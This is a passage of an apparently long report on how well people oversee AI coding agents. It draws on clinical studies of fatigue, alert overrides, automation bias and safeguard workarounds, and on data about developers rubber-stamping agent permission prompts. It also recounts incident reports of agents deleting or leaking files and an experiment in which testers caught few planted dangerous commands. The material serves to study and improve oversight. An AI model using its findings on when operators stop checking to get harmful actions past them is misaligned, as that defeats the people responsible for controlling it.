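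Interruptions can also be hard to reduce. In a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, some nurses wore vests asking people not to interrupt them. In the vest group, the share of doses interrupted rose from 13.4% before the trial to 15.0% during it. Nurses with vests made errors in 7.1% of doses, compared with 6.2% for nurses without them.

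### Changes over the course of a shift

Washing hands between patients is more like reading an approval prompt than most clinical tasks are, because it takes seconds, everyone knows the rule, and skipping it once rarely has a visible consequence. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed 13.7 million occasions on which more than 4,000 staff in 35 hospitals should have cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a 12-hour shift. It fell faster on intense shifts and was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

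AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a US government agency's summary, reports that hand-hygiene compliance was about 43% in the first hour of a shift and 35% in the last. Compliance fell by about a fifth, but even in the first hour staff skipped more than half of the occasions. According to Infection Control Today, the data came from soap-dispenser sensors that read staff badges. These sensors can record whether someone used the dispenser around the time they entered or left a room, but not what they did inside. If late visits differ from early ones, some of the decline could be due to differences in the work rather than changes in the staff.

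That problem is worse for a well-known study of antibiotics. In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues examined 21,867 visits to primary care clinics for coughs, sore throats and similar infections. Antibiotics don't help with many of these infections, but prescribing them is quicker than explaining why they aren't needed. Doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe antibiotics in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first, according to Consultant360's *'Decision fatigue' may lead to unnecessary antibiotics*. For conditions that should not need antibiotics, the prescribing rate rose from about 30% of visits at the start of the afternoon to nearly 35%.

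The 26% is probably an increase in odds, which is how Patient Care Online's *Antibiotic Prescriptions for ARIs More Likely at Day’s End* reported an earlier version of the work. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Linder put the effect at about 5% more patients. The study's main weakness is that patients were not randomly assigned to time slots. Doctors also run late as a session goes on, and a doctor who is behind has a reason to choose the quick option even if she isn't tired. A 2018 review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, found that prescribing rose with the number of patients a doctor saw per day. In interviews published in November 2026 as *General practitioners’ perspectives on treatment decisions and interprofessional care for women*, one GP said that with four emergencies waiting, giving the antibiotic was "much easier, much faster".

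### The dispute over decision fatigue

Linder's result became a standard example of decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions wears people out and worsens their later decisions. The most famous example concerns Israeli parole judges, who granted parole more often early in the day and after a meal break. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, published in May 2026, traces the concept to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited mental resource. Two large projects that tried to replicate evidence for that theory, with 23 laboratories in 2016 and 36 in 2021, found effects close to zero. The military study looked for Linder's pattern and found no consistent trend across the day in antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections.

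The best field test so far comes from a Swedish telephone advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, set their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to data on the 231,076 calls. They expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, because caution takes less thought, and to fall back on the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint.

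The study's design avoids the problem that patients who call late in a shift differ from those who call early. In the early afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and the phone system sends each caller to whichever nurse is free. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked a little over half an hour and taken about four. The two groups rated callers almost identically. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 1.07 times as high among the nurses near the end of their shift, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.20, and the difference in average urgency was similarly small. A comparison of calls before and after breaks also found no effect. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one in the expected direction.

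The team also showed how easily they could have mistaken other effects for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. People who call at midnight are a different group, and many clinics are shut by then, so the rise may not reflect growing tiredness among the nurses.

This is strong evidence against a general decline over a normal working day, but weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers had no record of which ratings were correct. Tired nurses could give the same mix of ratings as rested ones but assign more of them to the wrong callers. The work also differs from approving prompts. A nurse takes about 21 calls in a shift, and software guides her through the symptoms. She can't press Enter without listening, because each call has a worried person on the line who keeps talking until she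 responds.

Dai's results need not conflict with these. A nurse may judge her twenty-sixth caller as well as her first and still skip the hand gel, because she has become less willing to perform small, tedious steps while her judgment remains more or less intact. This would be a problem for a developer, because reading a prompt before approving it is also a small, tedious step.

### What a designer can use

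The directions carry over better than the numbers.

| Condition | Clinical evidence | Use in designing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep and very long shifts | 36% more serious errors on shifts of 24 hours or more, at one hospital | Model it, but expect a ten-hour day to do less |
| Workload per person | Errors rose when patients per doctor rose by about a third; the share due to workload is unknown | Model it, and test several loads |
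| Repeated interruptions | About 13% more errors per interruption among nurses; mixed results elsewhere | Model interruptions in the middle of a check |
| Hours into the shift | Hand cleaning down by about a fifth over 12 hours; no change in triage ratings | Model it for quick routine steps |
| Number of decisions already made | No dependable effect apart from the conditions above | Don't add a separate penalty |

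These conditions can't be adjusted one at a time. If the employer of the engineer with four coding agents cuts her day from ten hours to eight to reduce her fatigue, but leaves her with the same two hundred prompts, she has to answer 25 an hour instead of 20. A similar change went wrong in ROSTERS, where the load per doctor rose by 31%. A shorter day needs either fewer prompts or a second operator, with a proper handover between the two operators. Even with an hour's overlap, night interns in the 2004 trial often lacked details about patients the day intern had admitted.

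The studies also found frequent errors among workers who were fresh or uninterrupted. Nurses made a clinical error in a quarter of doses even without interruptions, and hospital staff skipped most hand cleaning in the first hour of a shift. A developer who assumes that a fresh operator reads every prompt, and then adjusts by a third for fatigue, is likely to be more wrong about the fresh operator than about the effect of fatigue.

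The absolute error rates in clinical studies do not transfer to AI oversight. A nurse who gives a wrong dose makes the error herself, whereas an operator's error is failing to stop someone else's. Clinical errors are also common enough that staff expect them, but an operator may go weeks without seeing a harmful prompt, and people catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. The largest sleep effects do not apply either, because an engineer overseeing AI does not normally work 34 hours at a stretch.

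The 2004 trial also counted how many of the interns' serious errors were caught before they reached the patient. These figures come closer to measuring oversight, though Landrigan and colleagues did not collect them for that purpose. On the long shifts, 91 of 176 errors were caught, and on the short shifts, 50 of 91. The nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors responsible for catching them kept the same hours throughout. They were trained, knew the patients and expected interns to make mistakes, yet about half of the errors got past them on both schedules. A developer who claims that one engineer catches nearly everything four agents get wrong should support the claim with measurements from that job.

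Such measurements can mislead in the same way as the Swedish midnight calls. If operators approve more harmful actions at six in the evening than at ten in the morning, they may be tired, or the agents may be doing riskier work because the team deploys its software at the end of the day. Where shifts overlap and the software can send prompts to either operator at random, the developer can use Andersson's comparison to separate the effect of fatigue from that of riskier work.

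## What clinical studies show about ignored alerts and bypassed safeguards

Two medical tasks resemble approving an AI agent's actions more closely than any others. Doctors who prescribe by computer answer prompts all day, and hospitals have logged their answers for more than twenty years. Nurses in many hospitals have to scan a barcode before they give a drug, and researchers have watched what they do when scanning hinders their work.

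### What an override rate measures

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by sending the order through unchanged, often after picking a reason from a list.

Overriding an alert is like approving an agent's action, because in both cases a person lets through something the software has held back. But a prescribing alert appears only when a rule flags a possible problem, whereas an approval prompt may appear for every action of a certain type, so the average prompt could be even less informative than the average alert. Also, a doctor who overrides an alert is defending her own decision, while an operator who approves an action is judging the software's decision.

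Doctors override most drug safety alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, except for serious overdose alerts, of which they overrode about a quarter. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2023 study of one hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

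Many of these overrides are medically justified. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to monitor for the side effect. In two studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false alarms. In one of them, reviewers agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of cases where she had overridden a valid alert. The three studies that looked for harm to patients found it after between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Of the two that also assessed whether the harm was preventable, one found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

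A high override rate therefore doesn't show by itself whether the overrides were appropriate. In one study in the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors in outpatient practices overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides, a difference that a hospital tracking only override rates would have missed.

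A doctor can override an alert appropriately without reading it. A doctor who dismissed every allergy alert unread could have scored about as well as her colleagues. In one survey that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. Similarly, if 199 of the 200 prompts from the engineer's four coding agents are harmless, she can approve them all unread and be right 99.5% of the time. A developer can't tell from her approval rate whether she is careful, because that depends on what she does with the one prompt she should refuse.

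### Total workload and repeated alerts

Two common explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts call for different remedies. Clinicians may have too much to sort through, in which case fewer useless alerts should help, or they may get used to an alert over time, in which case changing its appearance might help. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

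The total amount of work made no measurable difference. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as those who saw fewer. The number of reminders per visit did matter, and so did repetition, which Ancker and colleagues defined as the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Acceptance dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. (They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts to begin with, so the drug-alert data can't show much about what made acceptance worse.)

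The workload result is limited because the number of patients per year partly reflects whether someone works full time, and a part-time doctor can still have a frantic afternoon. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Their result is compatible with the ROSTERS trial, in which errors rose with the number of patients each doctor was looking after at once.

Ignoring reminders may also cause some of the repetition, since a reminder that a clinician ignores will probably come back at the next visit. And clinicians are right to ignore some repeats. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. If a patient took a drug without trouble last year, that is some evidence that she can take it again.

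This study did not support the second explanation, that people get used to an alert. But Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders, and only the flu-vaccine reminder showed an early peak and then a fall, probably because patients had their vaccinations elsewhere as the season went on. Other studies suggest that people do get used to alerts. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In another, which van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, override rates for some allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Habituation remains plausible, but repeats are a better place for a developer to start because they are easy to find in a log. If an agent asks four times in one afternoon whether it may run the same test, the operator learns almost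 nothing from the last three prompts.

### Accepting wrong advice from a computer

Alerts can also be wrong or fail to appear. An operator has the same problem when an agent describes a deletion as "clearing temporary files" but the folder holds customer records. Several researchers have measured automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, by deliberately giving clinicians bad advice.

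Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The students had no computer alerts for some patients and correct alerts for others. For the rest, the software gave no alert about the dangerous drug but warned them about a safe one.

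| Computer support | Students prescribed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, which is why hospitals put up with alerts. But the students did far worse with wrong alerts than with none, even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check them against a drug reference built into the system.

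Lyell and colleagues also varied the load by using lists of eight drugs instead of three in some scenarios and having the software interrupt the student with a dose calculation in others. Neither changed how often students followed wrong advice. This may be because they were already skipping the check in the easy scenarios, so extra load could not reduce checking much further. In 2019 Lyell reported that people spent less of their time checking prescriptions when they had computer support, and that those who checked less made more errors when the support was wrong. Practising doctors might behave differently from the participants in the 2017 experiment, who were students and whose errors could not hurt anyone.

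In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate displayed. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong estimate from the AI overturned a correct judgement. The study did not find that time pressure made this more frequent, though with 28 participants it could easily have missed a modest change. Time pressure did make the experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting errors were larger.

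Even without time pressure, plausible evidence can lead doctors to abandon a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

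These numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more kindly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about approval prompts that include the agent's own explanation. The explanation helps when the agent is right, but may make the operator less likely to refuse when the agent is wrong. Chanda's doctors also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage operators rarely have.

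Experience helps clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Operators come to trust an agent in the same way when it has been right all morning.

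Developers cannot find out how much operators rely on an agent by asking whether they trust it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Operators may also act on an AI's error even when their own assessment is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, trainees chose the treatment plan that fitted the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly.

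Clinicians do not always defer to AI. The nurse pilot contrasts its result with that of a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and mostly trusted themselves. Specialists looking at images in their own field have strong opinions of their own, which an operator reading an unfamiliar command in a project that an agent wrote may lack.

### How nurses got round barcode scanners

Hospitals introduced barcode scanning to stop nurses from giving the wrong drug or giving it to the wrong patient. The nurse fetches the drugs, checks each label against the electronic record, scans each package, scans the patient's wristband, gives the drug and records it. If the drug and patient don't match, the computer raises an alert.

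Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used these systems at five American hospitals. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and managers, and sat in on meetings about the system. At one hospital they took part in a formal exercise that listed ways the process could fail. They also analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses. Each method could reveal things the others missed. For example, the logs included the reasons nurses typed in, but researchers had to observe in person to see barcodes taped to door frames.

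The study found 15 types of workaround. Seven left out a step, such as scanning the wristband or having a second nurse check a high-risk drug. In another, nurses did the steps in the wrong order, recording a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. The remaining seven changed how a step worked or added an unauthorised one, such as muting the alarms.

Using a spare wristband barcode takes several steps, and each makes sense to the nurse at the time.

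1. The computer is on a cart that is too big for the patient's room, so it stays in the corridor. The patient is asleep with the wristband under the blankets.
2. The nurse needs a wristband scan before she can record the dose in the normal way. She could wake the patient and struggle with the scanner, or type in a reason for skipping the scan.
3. Someone has printed a copy of the patient's barcode and stuck it to the door frame. She scans that instead, and the computer accepts it.
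4. She walks in and gives the drug. If she has the wrong bed, no alarm will sound, because the computer has already matched the drug to the name on the door frame.

Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' barcodes on carts, clipboards, supply cupboards and scanners, and some nurses wore several patients' copies on their sleeves. The computer can't distinguish scanning a copy from a proper check, so the override log would show nothing wrong.

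A second workaround saves only a few seconds. Suppose a patient needs 200 mg of a drug and the nurse has four packages that each appear to hold a 50 mg tablet.

1. She should scan all four packages.
2. They look identical, so she scans the first one four times.
3. The computer adds up four scans of 50 mg and records the correct dose.
4. If one of the other packages holds a different strength, or a similar-looking drug, the patient gets it anyway.

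When an agent makes four deletion requests in a row and the operator reads only the first path, she is doing much the same as a nurse who checks one package and assumes the rest are correct.

Koppel and colleagues describe some workarounds as clearly intentional trade-offs, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan, but they did not count how many were deliberate. Most of the 15 types, such as taping a barcode to a door frame, would be hard to do by accident. A few could be oversights. In one system, nurses missed extra instructions hidden behind an icon that looked the same whether or not there was anything to read. None of the workarounds was malicious, and most saved time.

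The workarounds came mainly from problems with the equipment and the way the hospital organised the work. The study lists 31 causes, including dead batteries, chewed or soaked wristbands, similar beeps for right and wrong scans, and tablets in a different strength from the one ordered. Some barcodes would not scan because another label covered them, sometimes a reminder to scan the barcode. Nurses also said they skipped scans because there were too few staff. All 15 types of workaround had both technical and organisational causes. Seventeen years later, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025) still lists unreadable barcodes, inflexible software and poor fit with the nurses' work.

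Developers can learn little from the reasons people type into override logs. Nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of doses, and in about three quarters of those cases they recorded only that the scan had failed. That could mean a torn label, a broken scanner or a nurse in a hurry. Koppel and colleagues warn that the override data do not show how common each workaround was. They also did not measure harm to patients, and the nurses knew they were being watched, which probably made them more careful than usual.

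The scanners were still worth having. In a later year at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed their planned action after 23,828 alerts, or nearly four for every thousand scans of a drug or patient. That is a reason to repair a bypassed safeguard rather than remove it. Koppel and colleagues conclude that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it", and they doubt that more rules would help.

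### Monitor alarms

Bedside monitors are an extreme case of too many signals. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the body that accredits many American hospitals, reports that one patient can set off several hundred alarms a day and that 85% to 99% of alarms need no action. Staff respond by turning alarms down, turning them off or setting their limits too wide.

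The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012. The patient died in 80 of them and permanently lost some function in 13. Someone had wrongly turned off an alarm in 36 of the incidents, and staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to in 25. These reports show that turning off an alarm can be fatal, but because hospitals submit them voluntarily, they cannot show how often alarms fail or whether the problem is growing.

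The problem persists with newer, wearable monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. In some studies, nurses worn out by earlier experience with alarms had deliberately disabled or avoided them.

### Conditions that predict a workaround

The same few conditions recur across these studies, and a designer can check an AI product for each of them before release. Most of the evidence is observational, and the studies do not rank the causes by strength.

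- The shortcut is quicker than the safe route. Time how long it takes to approve an action, to refuse it with an explanation, and to choose "always allow".
- Nearly all the prompts are harmless, or they repeat a question the operator has already answered. For each type of prompt, check how often anyone has refused.
- The operator can't complete the check. Look for file paths that the screen cuts off, changes that won't load and prompts that expire while she is reading.
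- The software accepts a substitute for the check. A single keypress, or a reason box that takes one letter, is as easy to satisfy as a scanner with a spare barcode.
- The prompt comes at a bad moment or goes to the wrong person. A doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) opened a chart "with a very specific goal" and had no time for an alert about something else.
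- The operator believes the software will catch the error. Some nurses stopped reading labels because they expected the scanner to warn them, and an agent with a long run of good work may have the same effect.
- The rule doesn't fit the staffing. Multiply the number of prompts by the time it takes to read one, and compare the result with the hours the operator actually has.

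## What people do when they supervise AI agents

Software developers adopted AI agents earlier than most other workers, so nearly all the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from them. Companies that sell agents have published usage logs, and researchers have studied code reviews, surveyed practitioners and collected accident reports. Since August 2026, a few experiments have also counted the harmful actions that people failed to stop.

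### Approval rates

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company reported a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It wrote that a rate that high "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", and gave the rate as one reason for handing most approvals to an automated classifier.

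Many users probably are, but you can't tell from an approval rate, for the same reason that you can't tell from a doctor's override rate. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 approval prompts, 20 of them for harmful actions.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses all 20 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones | 93% | 0 | 50 |
| Refuses 70 harmless actions and approves everything else | 93% | 20 | 70 |
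| Never reads | 100% | 20 | 0 |

Two of these reviewers approve exactly 93% of actions, but one stops every harmful action and the other stops none. The perfect reviewer approves more than either. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of permission prompts, so they are clearly willing to refuse. But people reject plans because they want the work done differently, which is a much more common problem than a dangerous command, so the comparison doesn't show that they should have refused more commands.

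### Turning the prompts off

Approval rates also leave out users who no longer see prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets every action run without a prompt, in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that as people learn, they shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

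The data fit that account, but interrupting an agent doesn't necessarily mean catching a harmful action. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented one. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer beginners towards approving each step. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped before their 750th session, in which case the experienced group was different from the start.

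Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction. Developers therefore can't judge how carefully people supervise an agent by whether they intervene more or less often.

Blanket approval has since become common. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing everything. If the engineer with four coding agents allows any Python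 program to run because she wants to stop the prompts about running tests, she also approves any deletion that a Python script can perform.

### Reviewing agents' code over several months

Analyses of usage logs mostly compare different people. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time as they reviewed pull requests, which are proposed code changes that are checked before they are added to a project. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public GitHub projects. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

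| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Line comments fell by 22%. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Approval rose less on that simpler comparison of halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest stayed the same.

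Between January and June 2025, the share of agents' pull requests that reviewers approved rose from 30.7% to about 39%. Over the same period, the approval rate for pull requests that people wrote for the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or habituation made them check less. They favour habituation under a growing workload.

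Their main argument against *earned trust* is that reviewers who only trusted the agent more would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. Instead, reviewers left fewer comments, and the drop was largest among those whose approval rates rose most. This is weak evidence because reviewers comment mainly when they find a problem, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. A drop in comments may be a useful warning sign for monitoring, but it doesn't show why it happened.

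Another result is stronger evidence against earned trust. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, but the calendar date hardly did. If agents were earning more trust by steadily improving, the date should have mattered. Even so, a reviewer who also assigns the agent's tasks may learn which ones it does well, so the code she sees would improve as she gains experience. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out.

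The longer delays suggest a backlog, since a pull request delayed 13 hours presumably spends most of that time waiting to be read. But the study found no clear relationship between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about backlogs. It analysed the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests that received a human review with comments fell from 39% to 21%.

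Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review. They used it on a few pull requests and approved the extra ones without careful review. If habituation were the only cause, the number of commented reviews should have fallen too. Limited capacity and habituation are hard to separate completely, because a heavier load also brings more repetition.

The company saw no jump in faulty code. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Most of the unread code may have been fine, or the automated reviewers that the company introduced may have caught defects that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals and bug fixes misses many defects and incidents.

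All three explanations probably contribute. How much each contributes matters for choosing a remedy, since fewer pull requests would relieve a backlog but do little about well-founded trust. It matters less for estimating the danger. A reviewer who reads less because the agent has earned her trust is just as likely to miss its rare bad change as one who has stopped paying attention.

The exact rates in the GitHub study are already out of date, because its data end in July 2025 and agents have improved a lot since then. Mistakes in code review are also easier to undo than mistakes in approving an action, since a team can reverse a bad change after merging it.

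### What operators say about their own checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests, then surveyed another 115 with questions based on the interviews. Of the 107 respondents who were asked about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

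The interviewees explained their shortcuts much as overloaded hospital staff do. One said "there's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another objected that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the agent's code, and only tested that it worked before releasing it.

People also ration their attention. Of those asked, 76.6% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous. It would not have helped the engineer at half past six, because she expected a deletion request and the path looked like all the others.

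A larger survey shows that developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers therefore can't assume that their most careful code reviewers will read an agent's approval requests.

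Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, and the gap remained. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven action types. One of Salerno's interviewees said that reading "horror stories" had made them more cautious, so warnings may work on some people, but a developer should not rely on them.

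Developers who inspected the line-by-line list of an agent's changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive files or changes to live systems without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that the list gives people something concrete to check. It could also be that careful people are more likely to open the list.

The same survey helps explain how an agent can save work and still exhaust its operator. Of the developers surveyed, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they had not written, tracking changes across files and agents, and judging whether the output was correct and complete. An employer who considers only the hours saved may give the operator another agent to supervise.

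Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues suspect that their figure of 33.6% is too low, since people may not notice or admit that they have become careless. Data quality is also a concern in the survey by Wu and colleagues, who kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots, rushed answers and other unusable responses.

### Reports of damaged files

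*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub. In 158 reports, the harm had happened. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet caused harm.

In 105 reports, the way the user handled approvals contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In one, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to turn the protection off for one job, but it stayed off afterwards.

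In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Even a well-rested operator who reads every word of that prompt can't tell whether the command is safe, so the developer has to show what it will do.

Zhong and colleagues say people turn off the prompts because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. The researchers link this to decision fatigue, but the Swedish study of telephone nurses found no sign of it, and the time the prompts take is enough to explain why people turn them off.

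These reports aren't enough to measure how much risk auto-approval adds. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off. This similarity doesn't mean that auto-approval adds no risk, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and nobody knows how many accidents go unreported. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions with and without prompts, and the harm in each.

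The reports are more useful for judging how bad a miss can be. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved leaked secrets or files that nobody could fully recover. Of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. If an operator turns off the prompts because her project has a backup, that backup may not cover the files the agent damages.

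### Experiments that counted misses

The logs, code reviews, surveys and accident reports don't show how many harmful actions an operator lets through per prompt, which is the number a developer most needs. Measuring it requires knowing which actions were harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant them.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. They caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

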